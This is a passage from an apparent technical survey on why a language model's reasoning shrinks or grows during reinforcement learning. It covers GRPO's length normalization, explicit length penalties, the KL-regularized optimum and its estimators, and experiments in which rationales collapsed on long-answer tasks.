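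Tightening the bound probably has only a small effect on length. Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, tightens it by averaging over several rationales before taking the logarithm. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used JEPO with four rationales per prompt, Llama's rationales on proofs ended at 34 tokens instead of 9. On Alpaca, JEPO made almost no difference to length.

The parallel with VAEs also has limits. Researchers usually attribute posterior collapse to the KL term, although the Levenshtein paper notes that the mechanism is poorly understood and that similar solutions can arise without the approximation that introduces it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' main runs on proofs had no KL penalty, so such a penalty cannot have caused the collapse there. An ignored code also need not be short. The closest equivalent in a language model is a rationale of any length that has no effect on the answer,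 so some further pressure must make it shrink.

### Division by response length

Some algorithms change the length of reasoning through the way they average the loss. Let $y_i$ be a complete response, with rationale and answer, and $|y_i|$ its number of tokens. Without the limit on update size, the GRPO objective for one prompt is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}$$

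where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Each token gets a weight of about $A_i/|y_i|$. If two correct responses both have an advantage of +1, each token of a 100-token response gets 0.01 and each token of a 400-token response gets 0.0025. The update favours the shorter one. Among wrong responses, the bias runs the other way and favours longer ones.

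Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on accuracy. When only one response in a group is correct, there is no other correct response to compare it with, so the preference for long wrong responses dominates. When nearly all are correct, the preference for short correct responses dominates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO to remove this bias. It drops both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation:

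$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)\sum_t \rho_{i,t}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward. These advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. Removing the division by the standard deviation can matter as much as removing the division by length. For the four rationales in the table, GRPO gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. It would give the same values if the differences in reward were a hundred times smaller, so a trivial benefit from brevity can have as much influence as a large one.

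Most of the evidence on division by length concerns responses growing longer. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, responses lengthened as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, they kept lengthening after the gains in reward had slowed, while wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. The team also found division by response length in all five open-source versions of PPO it checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the bias may have contributed to the growth in response length there. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

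The clearest case of shortening involves GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. When a response's probability changes too much, GSPO drops all of its tokens from the update. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under common settings, GSPO drops more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and so does the preference for brevity. When the team trained a Qwen vision-language model with each method, changing only the loss, responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

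Multiplying each response's loss by its length stopped the shrinkage and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 43.6% to 45.6%. But adding harder mathematics problems to the training data also made responses grow, even with GSPO, so whether responses shrink or grow depends on both the loss and the data. Shrinkage can also occur without division by length, as it did in Mule and colleagues' rationales for comparing research ideas under Dr. GRPO.

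### Explicit length penalties

Developers sometimes reward shorter reasoning to save computation. This is a separate cause of collapse, because the reward no longer depends only on the answer.

In three runs, Lee and colleagues combined their brevity bonus for correct answers with a length penalty on wrong ones. The bonus was worth up to 0.3, and the maximum penalty was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three runs collapsed by the team's definition, including the one whose maximum penalty was 30 times smaller than the maximum bonus. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 88.8% to between 61.8% and 66.2%, with responses of 901 to 1,453 tokens. Only one of the two bonus-only runs described earlier collapsed.

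GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can explain why such a small penalty matters. When every response in a group is wrong, a correctness reward alone gives none of them an advantage. With a length penalty, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales that difference up. In a group of two wrong responses with different lengths, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the penalty. Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as potentially diverging, but the division also caps them, at about 3.9 in a group of 16. The same rescaling applies to the brevity bonus when every response is correct, which may be how one of the runs without a penalty collapsed.

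These five runs are too few to show that the length penalty caused the collapse. Four collapsed, and the one that didn't was among the two runs without the penalty. That would happen 40% of the time even if the penalty made no difference. The team's wider comparison of 11 reward designs does support the conclusion, since continuous length penalties on wrong answers consistently led to collapse. How the penalty would cause collapse is less certain. The paper's printed formula for the three penalised runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but the paper's explanation depends on the opposite.

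Length penalties can also end up making responses longer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that fell as responses got longer, whether or not they were correct. At first, responses got shorter and accuracy held. Later, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. The team conjectures that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced incoherent text.

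Song and Zheng report the most complete collapse, in which the model left its reasoning block empty and guessed. This happened when they first tried rewarding responses for being shorter than others in the same group. In one of the two versions of this reward they describe, only groups with all answers correct received a length score, from 1 for the shortest response to 0 for the longest. In the other, as printed, the length score went to wrong answers, so a quick wrong guess earned more than a long failed attempt.

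The final method, L-GRPO, also applies only when every answer in a group is correct, but it measures each response against a fixed limit of 3,072 tokens. It shortened responses by 20% to 23% on five benchmarks without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The fixed limit may not explain this result, because within an all-correct group L-GRPO ranks and spaces responses exactly as the first failed version does, and GRPO's rescaling removes any difference in scale. L-GRPO also gave the length score a weight of only 0.000002. Training code commonly adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant could have weakened the length signal because the weight was so low.

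### Forces that lengthen reasoning

An answer-only reward can also build up reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this for their chain task, which no model of fixed depth can solve reliably in a single step if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Their result depends on the training data. Suppose the chains have $n$ points, and a share $c$ of the training examples start within a few steps of the end. With some further conditions, the model learns to take each step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a time of order

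$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The model can then follow chains from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any it saw in training. If every training example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. Easy examples, which start near the end, matter because a model that still wanders can reach the right end often enough to learn from its successes.

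The theorem also describes a useful kind of shortening, in which training favours direct walks over wandering ones, although both can earn nearly the full reward. Length then settles at the number of steps the problem needs.

The proof covers a single-layer model with simplified attention and a slight initial preference for stepping forward. An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on systems of arithmetic equations gave similar results. Training only on the hardest problems produced 52.9% accuracy on problems of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of easy and hard problems produced 96.2%. Neither the proof nor the experiment covers tasks where a direct answer works just as well, and reasoning has collapsed most often on those tasks.

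Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that reasoning grew during training even when the prompt was meant to prevent it. Qwen3 models have a non-thinking mode, in which the prompt supplies an empty reasoning block. The team trained three of these models in that mode, using GRPO with a correctness reward and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The extra reasoning appeared in the answer, after the empty block, so counting only the tokens inside the block would have missed it.

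To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues sampled responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model and compared each response's probability under the two prompts to measure how closely it resembled the model's thinking mode. Correct responses resembled thinking slightly more than wrong ones in the same group did. GRPO therefore reinforced thinking-like text, just as RLOO reinforced the 20-token rationale in the table.

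A single update based on these advantages moved the model's activations 0.75% of the way towards thinking mode. Shuffling the advantages within each group moved the activations 0.22% in the opposite direction, so the effect depended on which responses earned the reward. Much of the improvement came from an ability the model already had. Replacing a small part of the trained model's activations with the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain.

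## How does a KL penalty hold the reasoning in place?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective when a policy favours responses that the base policy rarely gives. If the base policy almost always reasons before answering, the penalty for shifting to direct answers can outweigh a small gain in reward. Whether it does depends on how rare direct answers were to begin with, how much extra reward they earn, and the penalty's coefficient β.

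### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, left out of the notation, the penalised objective given earlier becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the base policy's probability for each response by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

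Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the base policy and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this standard result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out which responses a perfectly trained policy would keep.

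### Direct answers against reasoned ones

Suppose every response is either a direct answer or a reasoned one. The base policy answers directly with probability $q$. All direct answers earn the same reward, all reasoned answers earn the same reward, and the direct ones earn $\Delta$ more. The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is then constant within each group, and the odds of a direct answer at the optimum are

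$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{direct})}{\pi^*(\text{reasoned})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

These are the base policy's odds times an exponential factor. For a base policy that answers directly once in 1,000 responses, and an advantage of 0.05, the optimum looks like this:

| β | Factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ | Direct answers | Reward gained over the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0001 |
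| 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.35% | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 13% | 0.006 |
| 0.0072 | about 1,000 | about 50% | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 22,000 | 96% | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly all | 0.050 |

The change is abrupt. Direct answers go from 10% to 90% of responses as β falls from 0.0106 to 0.0055, which is roughly a halving. The even split comes where

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues derived the same condition for any two responses and checked it in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and a less probable one with a reward of 1.0. The condition predicted that the region favored at the optimum would change at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

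The critical β, at which the policy splits evenly between reasoning and direct answers, is proportional to the reward advantage but falls only slowly as direct answers become rarer in the base policy. Doubling the advantage to 0.10 doubles the critical β to 0.0145. With the advantage kept at 0.05, making direct answers a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, only halves the original critical β to 0.0036. A base policy that rarely skips its reasoning therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

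The audio run that collapsed and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both used β = 0.001. At that value, an advantage of 0.0069 is enough for an even split in this example. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, that is less than one percentage point of accuracy. With an anchor this weak, the outcome depends almost entirely on the sign of $\Delta$, which would explain why rationales shrank in one run and grew in the other.

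β has a meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. In Mule and colleagues' runs on research ideas, a correct choice earned 6 points more than a wrong one, so their higher coefficient of 0.0001 was equivalent to about 0.00002 with a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO also changes the scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation. With one wrong response among eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the division triples the weight of the reward against a penalty that stands outside it.

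Real rationales come in all lengths, and the same reweighting covers gradual shortening. Suppose the base policy's lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each extra token lowers the reward by $s$. The optimum is a bell curve of the same width with mean

$$\mu - \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

If rationale lengths have a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and every 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.01, the average rationale shrinks by 25 tokens at β = 0.04 and by 100 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 the formula gives a negative length, so the bell curve no longer applies and most rationales end up as short as possible.

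### What the anchor gives up

When direct and reasoned answers earn the same reward, $\Delta$ is 0 and the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the base policy's odds for any β above 0. Without a penalty, the objective does not determine these odds, and sampling noise can shift the policy towards either kind of answer. Even a tiny β is enough in principle to favour the base policy's odds, although its effect may take a long time to show above the noise.

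When direct answers receive more reward than reasoning, the optimal policy at any β gives them more often than the base policy did. A larger β preserves more of the reasoning but gives up reward. In the table, β = 0.05 preserves nearly all of the reasoning and forgoes nearly all of the available gain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse in general comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Giving up reward can still be worthwhile, because reward on the training problems is not the only aim. In Bandit, for example, reasoning helped mainly on professions left out of training.

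*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the policy cannot collapse under the penalty. The paper derives the same optimum and notes that any response with nonzero probability under the base policy keeps a nonzero probability, because $e^{R/\beta}$ is never zero. The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability can be too small to prevent collapse in practice. In the table's last row, reasoned answers have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so no training run would ever sample one.

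The penalty also applies to every change in the policy, including good ones. For example, suppose the base policy uses a better way of reasoning once in a million responses, and that this raises the reward by 0.3. By the same formula, it reaches half of all responses only when β falls to about 0.022. At β = 0.05, the optimum would use it in 0.04% of responses. A β between 0.0072 and 0.022 would hold back the shortcut and still allow the improvement. No such range exists if the improvement is rare enough or adds little enough reward, because any β large enough to stop the collapse would then block the improvement too.

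### Equal rewards and small coefficients

GX-Chen and colleagues study variety among good responses, not length, but two of their results are directly relevant to reasoning. One is that a small KL coefficient β turns minor differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. If β = 0.001 and the base policy assigns two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable under the optimal policy.

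The other concerns responses with equal rewards. The ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the base policy, whatever β is, so lowering β does nothing to promote a rare correct response over more common ones with the same reward. The later conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), concludes that under common settings the objective itself tends to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region, for either order of the two distributions in the divergence.

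Taken literally, the equal-reward result should protect reasoning on verifiable tasks even when β is tiny. A correct direct answer and a correct reasoned answer both earn 1. Suppose direct answers are right 80% of the time and reasoned ones 75%, which again gives an average advantage of 0.05. At a small β, the exact optimum for a prompt puts nearly all its probability on correct responses, and the odds of a direct answer among them are

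$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.999 \times 0.75} \approx 0.0011$$

Only about 0.1% of responses would be direct. For β = 0.001, the table gives nearly 100%.

The two calculations differ in what they assume training can change. The exact optimum assumes the policy has learned to give only correct responses, with or without reasoning, so direct answers no longer have an advantage. The calculation in the table assumes the policy can change how often it reasons but not how accurate each kind of response is. In that case, the formula holds with $\Delta$ as the difference in average reward.

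Real training lies somewhere between the two. A model can change a general habit, such as skipping its rationale, on all prompts at once, but learning to be right on every prompt is much harder. The collapse of the audio model at β = 0.001 suggests that the table is closer to real training.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, a remedy for lost variety. It adds reward to good responses that the base policy rarely gives, so that all good responses are equally probable at the optimum. This bonus would tend to favour long responses as well, because any particular long rationale is usually far less probable than a particular short answer.

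### Rewards that change during training

The derivation treats the reward of each response as fixed, but a log-probability reward changes as the policy learns the reference answer. The reward gap between direct and reasoned responses can then widen, close or change sign, so the formula is only approximate. It describes where training would lead if the current rewards stayed fixed, and that endpoint changes with every update.

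The scale of the reward also matters. In the earlier example of four rationales, the 20-token rationale scored 0.4 higher than the 300-token one. If very short rationales made up one response in 1,000 under the base policy, β would have to be about 0.058 for the trained policy to split evenly between short and long rationales with that gap in reward. That is eight times the β needed for an advantage of 0.05, so a coefficient that suits a correctness reward may do little against a log-probability reward.

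### Does the cost of collapse grow with the length of the reasoning?

A lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to imply that collapsing a 4,000-token rationale adds ten times as much KL as collapsing a 400-token one, which would protect long reasoning very well. The paper studies training without reference answers, where a response earns reward for agreeing with the model's other responses. Under a simple majority vote, one model learned to answer "1" to almost everything, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The paper's method, OM-GRPO, excludes the answer tokens from the update so that the reward can act only through the reasoning.

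They then argue that the KL penalty prevents the reasoning from collapsing instead. The penalty is a sum over the $T$ tokens of the rationale, and each term $\phi_t$ is zero or positive. If the collapsed policy departs from the base policy at a set $S$ of positions, with a cost of at least $c$ at each, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t \;\ge\; |S|\,c$$

If $S$ contains a constant fraction of all positions, the cost grows at least in proportion to $T$.

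The weak point is that last condition. A policy that stops reasoning at once departs from the base policy at a single position, where it ends the rationale. The rest of the rationale is never generated, so it adds nothing to the sum. If the policy then answers as the base policy does when it skips its reasoning, the total divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the figure given earlier for a complete switch from a one-in-1,000 base rate. This total is the same whether the base policy's rationales run to 100 tokens or 10,000. It depends only on how rarely the base policy skips its reasoning, and rises to 20.7 nats if that happens once in a billion responses. At β = 0.005, the coefficient Ye and colleagues used, the penalty for the one-in-1,000 switch is 0.035 units of reward. At β = 0.04 it is 0.28.

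Ye and colleagues use another lemma in the same paper to explain that a majority-vote reward corrupts the answer before the reasoning because a change confined to a few tokens accumulates little penalty. Ending the rationale early also changes only a few tokens, so it may accumulate little penalty too.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while studying how models learn to check their own work. It separates what a model writes from its decisions to stop or try again. In a summed KL penalty, an attempt of $L$ tokens contributes $L$ terms and the decision after it contributes one, so the penalty restrains the content far more than the decision. This assumes that the terms are similar in size, but in a collapse the single decision can contribute 6.9 nats while most content tokens contribute almost nothing. The paper's experiments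 compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on multiplication problems, so they do not test this part of the theory directly.

The KL penalty grows linearly with length when a policy keeps writing long rationales but fills them with text to which the base policy assigns low probability at every step. The penalty therefore discourages long, nonsensical rationales more strongly than it discourages leaving the rationale out.

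### Estimators and where the penalty goes

Two sample-based estimators of the divergence are common. For a token $y_t$, let $w_t$ be its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\log w_t, \qquad k_3 = w_t - 1 - \log w_t$$

Suppose a policy chooses at a single token whether to reason or answer directly, and training has raised its probability of answering directly from 0.001 to 0.5. When the policy answers directly, $k_1$ is 6.21 and $k_3$ is 5.22. When it reasons, $k_1$ is −0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.31. Both estimators average to the true KL divergence of 2.76, but $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less.

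An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee the right update. The gradient of an expected estimate $\hat K$ has two parts, because changing the parameters changes both the estimate for a given response and the chance of sampling that response:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \hat K] + \mathbb{E}[\hat K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

Some programs add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, which gives only the first part. Others subtract it from the reward as a plain number, which gives only the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what each combination does, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with all four:

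| Estimator | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Correct gradient; stable training | Average gradient of zero; unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse at every β tried | Biased gradient; stable training |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise, however large β is. A developer could set a high β, see the reasoning collapse anyway, and wrongly conclude that anchoring does not work. With $k_3$ in the reward, accuracy collapsed, but the comparison does not establish what happened to the length of the reasoning.

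GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this form acts at each token like a reversed KL divergence, with the base policy first. Training with it was stable, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

The reversal changes how well the anchor protects reasoning. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the reversed divergence is

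$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Apply this to the earlier example, with the choice between reasoning and answering made at the first token, and leave aside GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation. Direct answers then make up 3% of responses at β = 0.05 and 80% at β = 0.01, against 0.27% and 13% with the usual order. At β = 0.001 the reversed form is slightly more protective. It keeps about 2% of responses reasoned, where the usual form keeps practically none. When β is well below $\Delta$, the share of reasoned responses is about $\beta/\Delta$.

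A KL penalty placed in the reward can cancel out when the algorithm compares responses within a group. If every response in the group is a direct answer with about the same penalty, subtracting the group's average removes the penalty, and nothing then pulls the policy back towards reasoning. The penalty therefore has to act while the policy still samples some rationales, because it cannot be relied on to restore them afterwards.

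### Sums, averages and shorter rationales

The divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can add to the penalty. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which anchors a model to a teacher, writes the summed penalty as the average penalty per token times the length. A fixed β on the sum therefore acts like a weight of β times the length on the per-token average, and the paper warns that this can favour short outputs.

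Suppose training has changed a model's wording slightly, adding 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token. A 400-token rationale then adds 4 nats, less than the 6.9 nats from always answering directly. The two are equal at 690 tokens. Beyond that length, the penalty would push the model to abandon the reasoning it was meant to preserve. A 10,000-token rationale would add 100 nats, which is a penalty of 4 units of reward at β = 0.04.

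This does not contradict the optimum derived earlier. The model could also remove the penalty by returning to the base policy's wording, and at equal reward the exact optimum does so. But the reward may depend on the new wording, or it may be easier for the network to learn to write less than to restore thousands of small preferences. Shortening is then a quick way to lower the penalty during training, even though the best policy would still reason.

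In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to answer questions about several photographs of one scene. The reward penalizes the summed KL divergence between the model's predictions under the ordinary prompt and under a prompt with an added hint. They argue that this penalty alone could drive the model towards answers with little or no reasoning, so they add a length bonus. The bonus is zero below a minimum length, rises gradually until a second threshold, and then stays level up to a maximum length. The gradual rise discourages the model from stopping as soon as it qualifies for a bonus.

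With both terms, the model was more accurate and gave shorter responses than with ordinary GRPO. The divergence in this method compares one model under two prompts and does not involve a base policy. The method therefore illustrates the arithmetic of summed penalties but does not test KL anchoring.

Averaging the penalty over tokens keeps it from growing with the length of the response. In the same example, the 400-token rationale averages 0.01 nats per token, while a five-token direct answer that includes the 6.9-nat decision to stop averages about 1.4. Averaging changes the objective, though, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies and β needs retuning. GRPO's standard form divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the response, so the balance between them within that response doesn't change.

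In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a KL penalty can shorten responses. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. Every response earned zero reward, so only the KL penalty drove the updates. The minimum response length soon fell below 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this was likely because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

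That explanation is incomplete. The policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so at first the penalty is zero for responses of any length, and so is its gradient with $k_3$ in the loss. With no reward to gain, the optimum is the base policy, including its long rationales. Something else, perhaps numerical error, must have moved the model before a shorter response could reduce the penalty. In another run, on eight easier problems, the advantages also vanished once the model solved them all, but Fatemi and colleagues report only that progress stalled, not that responses collapsed. Length can evidently collapse while the KL penalty acts alone, but these small runs do not establish how or how often.

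## What happened when KL anchoring was tested directly against collapse?

In the most direct test, Kwiatkowski and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty in training runs where the rationales otherwise disappeared. The rationales survived, but the models predicted the reference answers less well than models whose rationales had collapsed. A separate penalty on short rationales had the same effect, so the KL penalty's constraint on the answer probably doesn't fully explain the worse predictions.

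### Models, datasets and rewards

The team trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH has about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR has about 39,000, all in mathematics and with short answers that a program can check. The other two datasets have long answers that can't be checked this way. NuminaProof pairs about 50,000 theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca pairs about 50,000 general instructions with replies.

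Six rewards were in the comparison. Here $\lvert a^\star\rvert$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer, and $a^\star_t$ is its token at position $t$:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if $a = a^\star$, otherwise 0 |
| Probability | $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)$ |
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star\rvert}\sum_t \pi_\theta(a^\star_t \mid p,z,a^\star_{<t})$ |
| Log-probability | $\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)$ |
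| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star\rvert}\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)$ |
| JEPO | $\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z_i)$ |

The probability reward equals the average binary reward the model would get if it answered many times after the same rationale. Both fail on long answers because the probability of a whole proof is close to zero whatever the rationale. Averaging over tokens or taking a logarithm keeps the reward at a usable size.

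All methods except JEPO used RLOO advantages, with 32 rationales per problem on mathematics and 4 on long answers. A supervised fine-tuning baseline learned to give the reference answer without a rationale. The KL coefficient was 0.001 on mathematics, and the main runs on long answers had no KL penalty.

The KL anchor was very weak even on mathematics. The binary reward in the training code was 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for an answer the program could not read. Because right and wrong answers in the correct format differed by 90 points, a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 was equivalent to about 0.00001 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

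### Recovery on mathematics

The next table gives average rationale length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets. Accuracy is measured on greedy answers, where the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Binary | Probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 (17%) | 321 (43%) | 314 (44%) | 299 (43%) | 5 (14%) |
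| Qwen, MATH | 222 (21%) | 452 (56%) | 429 (56%) | 381 (57%) | 5 (18%) |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 (10%) | 295 (29%) | 340 (32%) | 437 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 (14%) | 454 (38%) | 481 (39%) | 533 (38%) | 5 (12%) |

Rationales became shorter early in training with the log-probability reward and then recovered. On DeepScaleR, they ended up longer than with any other reward, so a log-probability reward does not always favour short reasoning.

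The rationales also improved the models' predictions. Llama's perplexity on MATH answers was 2.21 with the log-probability reward and 2.63 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 13.87 with the binary reward, which does not discourage confident wrong answers. A model trained on log-probabilities keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so it is less accurate when it samples its answers instead of taking the most likely one. With sampling, Qwen's accuracy on MATH was 44%, against 55% with the binary reward.

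The team repeated the mathematics runs with only 4 rationales per problem, as in the long-answer runs. Under the log-probability reward, Llama's rationales on MATH still ended at 284 tokens and Qwen's at 327, so small groups alone do not cause collapse. The KL penalty also differed between the mathematics and long-answer runs, but a coefficient of 0.001 is too small to be a likely reason for the recovery.

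### Collapse on long answers

On long answers, the rationales shrank to almost nothing under every reward that trained the model to predict the answers well. The table gives rationale length in tokens, with perplexity in brackets (lower is better).

| Model and dataset | Before training | Log-probability | Average log-probability | Average probability | JEPO | Probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
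|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 (3.62) | 9 (3.04) | 9 (3.06) | 9 (3.05) | 34 (3.04) | 470 (3.62) | 5 (3.04) |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 (3.27) | 5 (2.77) | 9 (2.78) | 10 (2.78) | 14 (2.78) | 225 (3.27) | 5 (2.77) |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 (3.85) | 14 (2.56) | 14 (2.57) | 9 (2.59) | 15 (2.57) | 59 (4.84) | 5 (2.56) |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 (4.04) | 17 (2.44) | 14 (2.44) | 15 (2.46) | 17 (2.45) | 17 (3.66) | 5 (2.44) |

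With the log-probability reward, perplexity matched that of supervised fine-tuning in all four rows. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the method had in effect become supervised fine-tuning.

Another measurement supports this. The team averaged each answer's probability over 32 rationales before taking the logarithm. If some rationales help more than others, the result is higher than the average log-probability after a single rationale. On MATH, averaging this way raised Llama's log-probability from −0.79 to −0.68 per token. On NuminaProof, it was −1.1124 either way, so whatever remained of the rationale had no measurable effect on the answer. Dividing by the length of a long proof makes any gap look smaller, but these two figures matched to four decimal places.

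Rationales collapsed just as far under the average-probability reward as under log-probability rewards, although the paper's discussion of collapse concentrates on the latter. This counts against the logarithm as the main cause. A log-probability reward penalizes rationales that only sometimes help, which favors consistent direct answers, but the average-probability reward contains no logarithm. However, both rewards still give a usable signal on long answers, and their gradients also train the reference answer directly.

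The plain probability reward left rationales long on proofs but shortened them on Alpaca, where it also worsened Llama's perplexity. Some Alpaca replies are probably short enough to have a non-negligible probability, and those few would dominate the reward.

### Length and reward within a single prompt

To find out what started the shortening, the team sampled 1,000 rationales from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems and measured how rationale length correlated with the answer's log-probability. On NuminaProof, the correlation was slightly positive but close to zero when they pooled all the samples, and clearly negative when they computed it for each problem and averaged the results.

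A small invented example shows how both can be true:

| Prompt | Rationale length | Log-probability reward | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −300 | +10 |
| A | 200 | −310 | −10 |
| B | 400 | −100 | +10 |
| B | 500 | −110 | −10 |

Across all four rows, the correlation between length and reward is +0.93 because prompt B has both longer rationales and an easier answer. Within each prompt, the shorter rationale earns the higher reward. RLOO compares only rationales for the same prompt, so it reinforces the shorter one for both prompts.

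The general rule is the law of total covariance. For length $L$ and reward $R$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\operatorname{Cov}(L,R \mid p)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid p],\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid p]\big)$$

The second term comes from differences between prompts, and a group-relative baseline removes it, so only the first term affects training. A developer who checks for a risk of collapse by plotting length against reward across a whole dataset could therefore miss it.

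Kwiatkowski and colleagues report three such comparisons:

| Reward and dataset | Pooled correlation | Average within prompts | Length early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, NuminaProof | Slightly positive | Clearly negative | Collapsed |
| Log-probability, MATH | Negative | Negative | Dipped |
| Probability, MATH | Slightly negative | Slightly positive | No dip |

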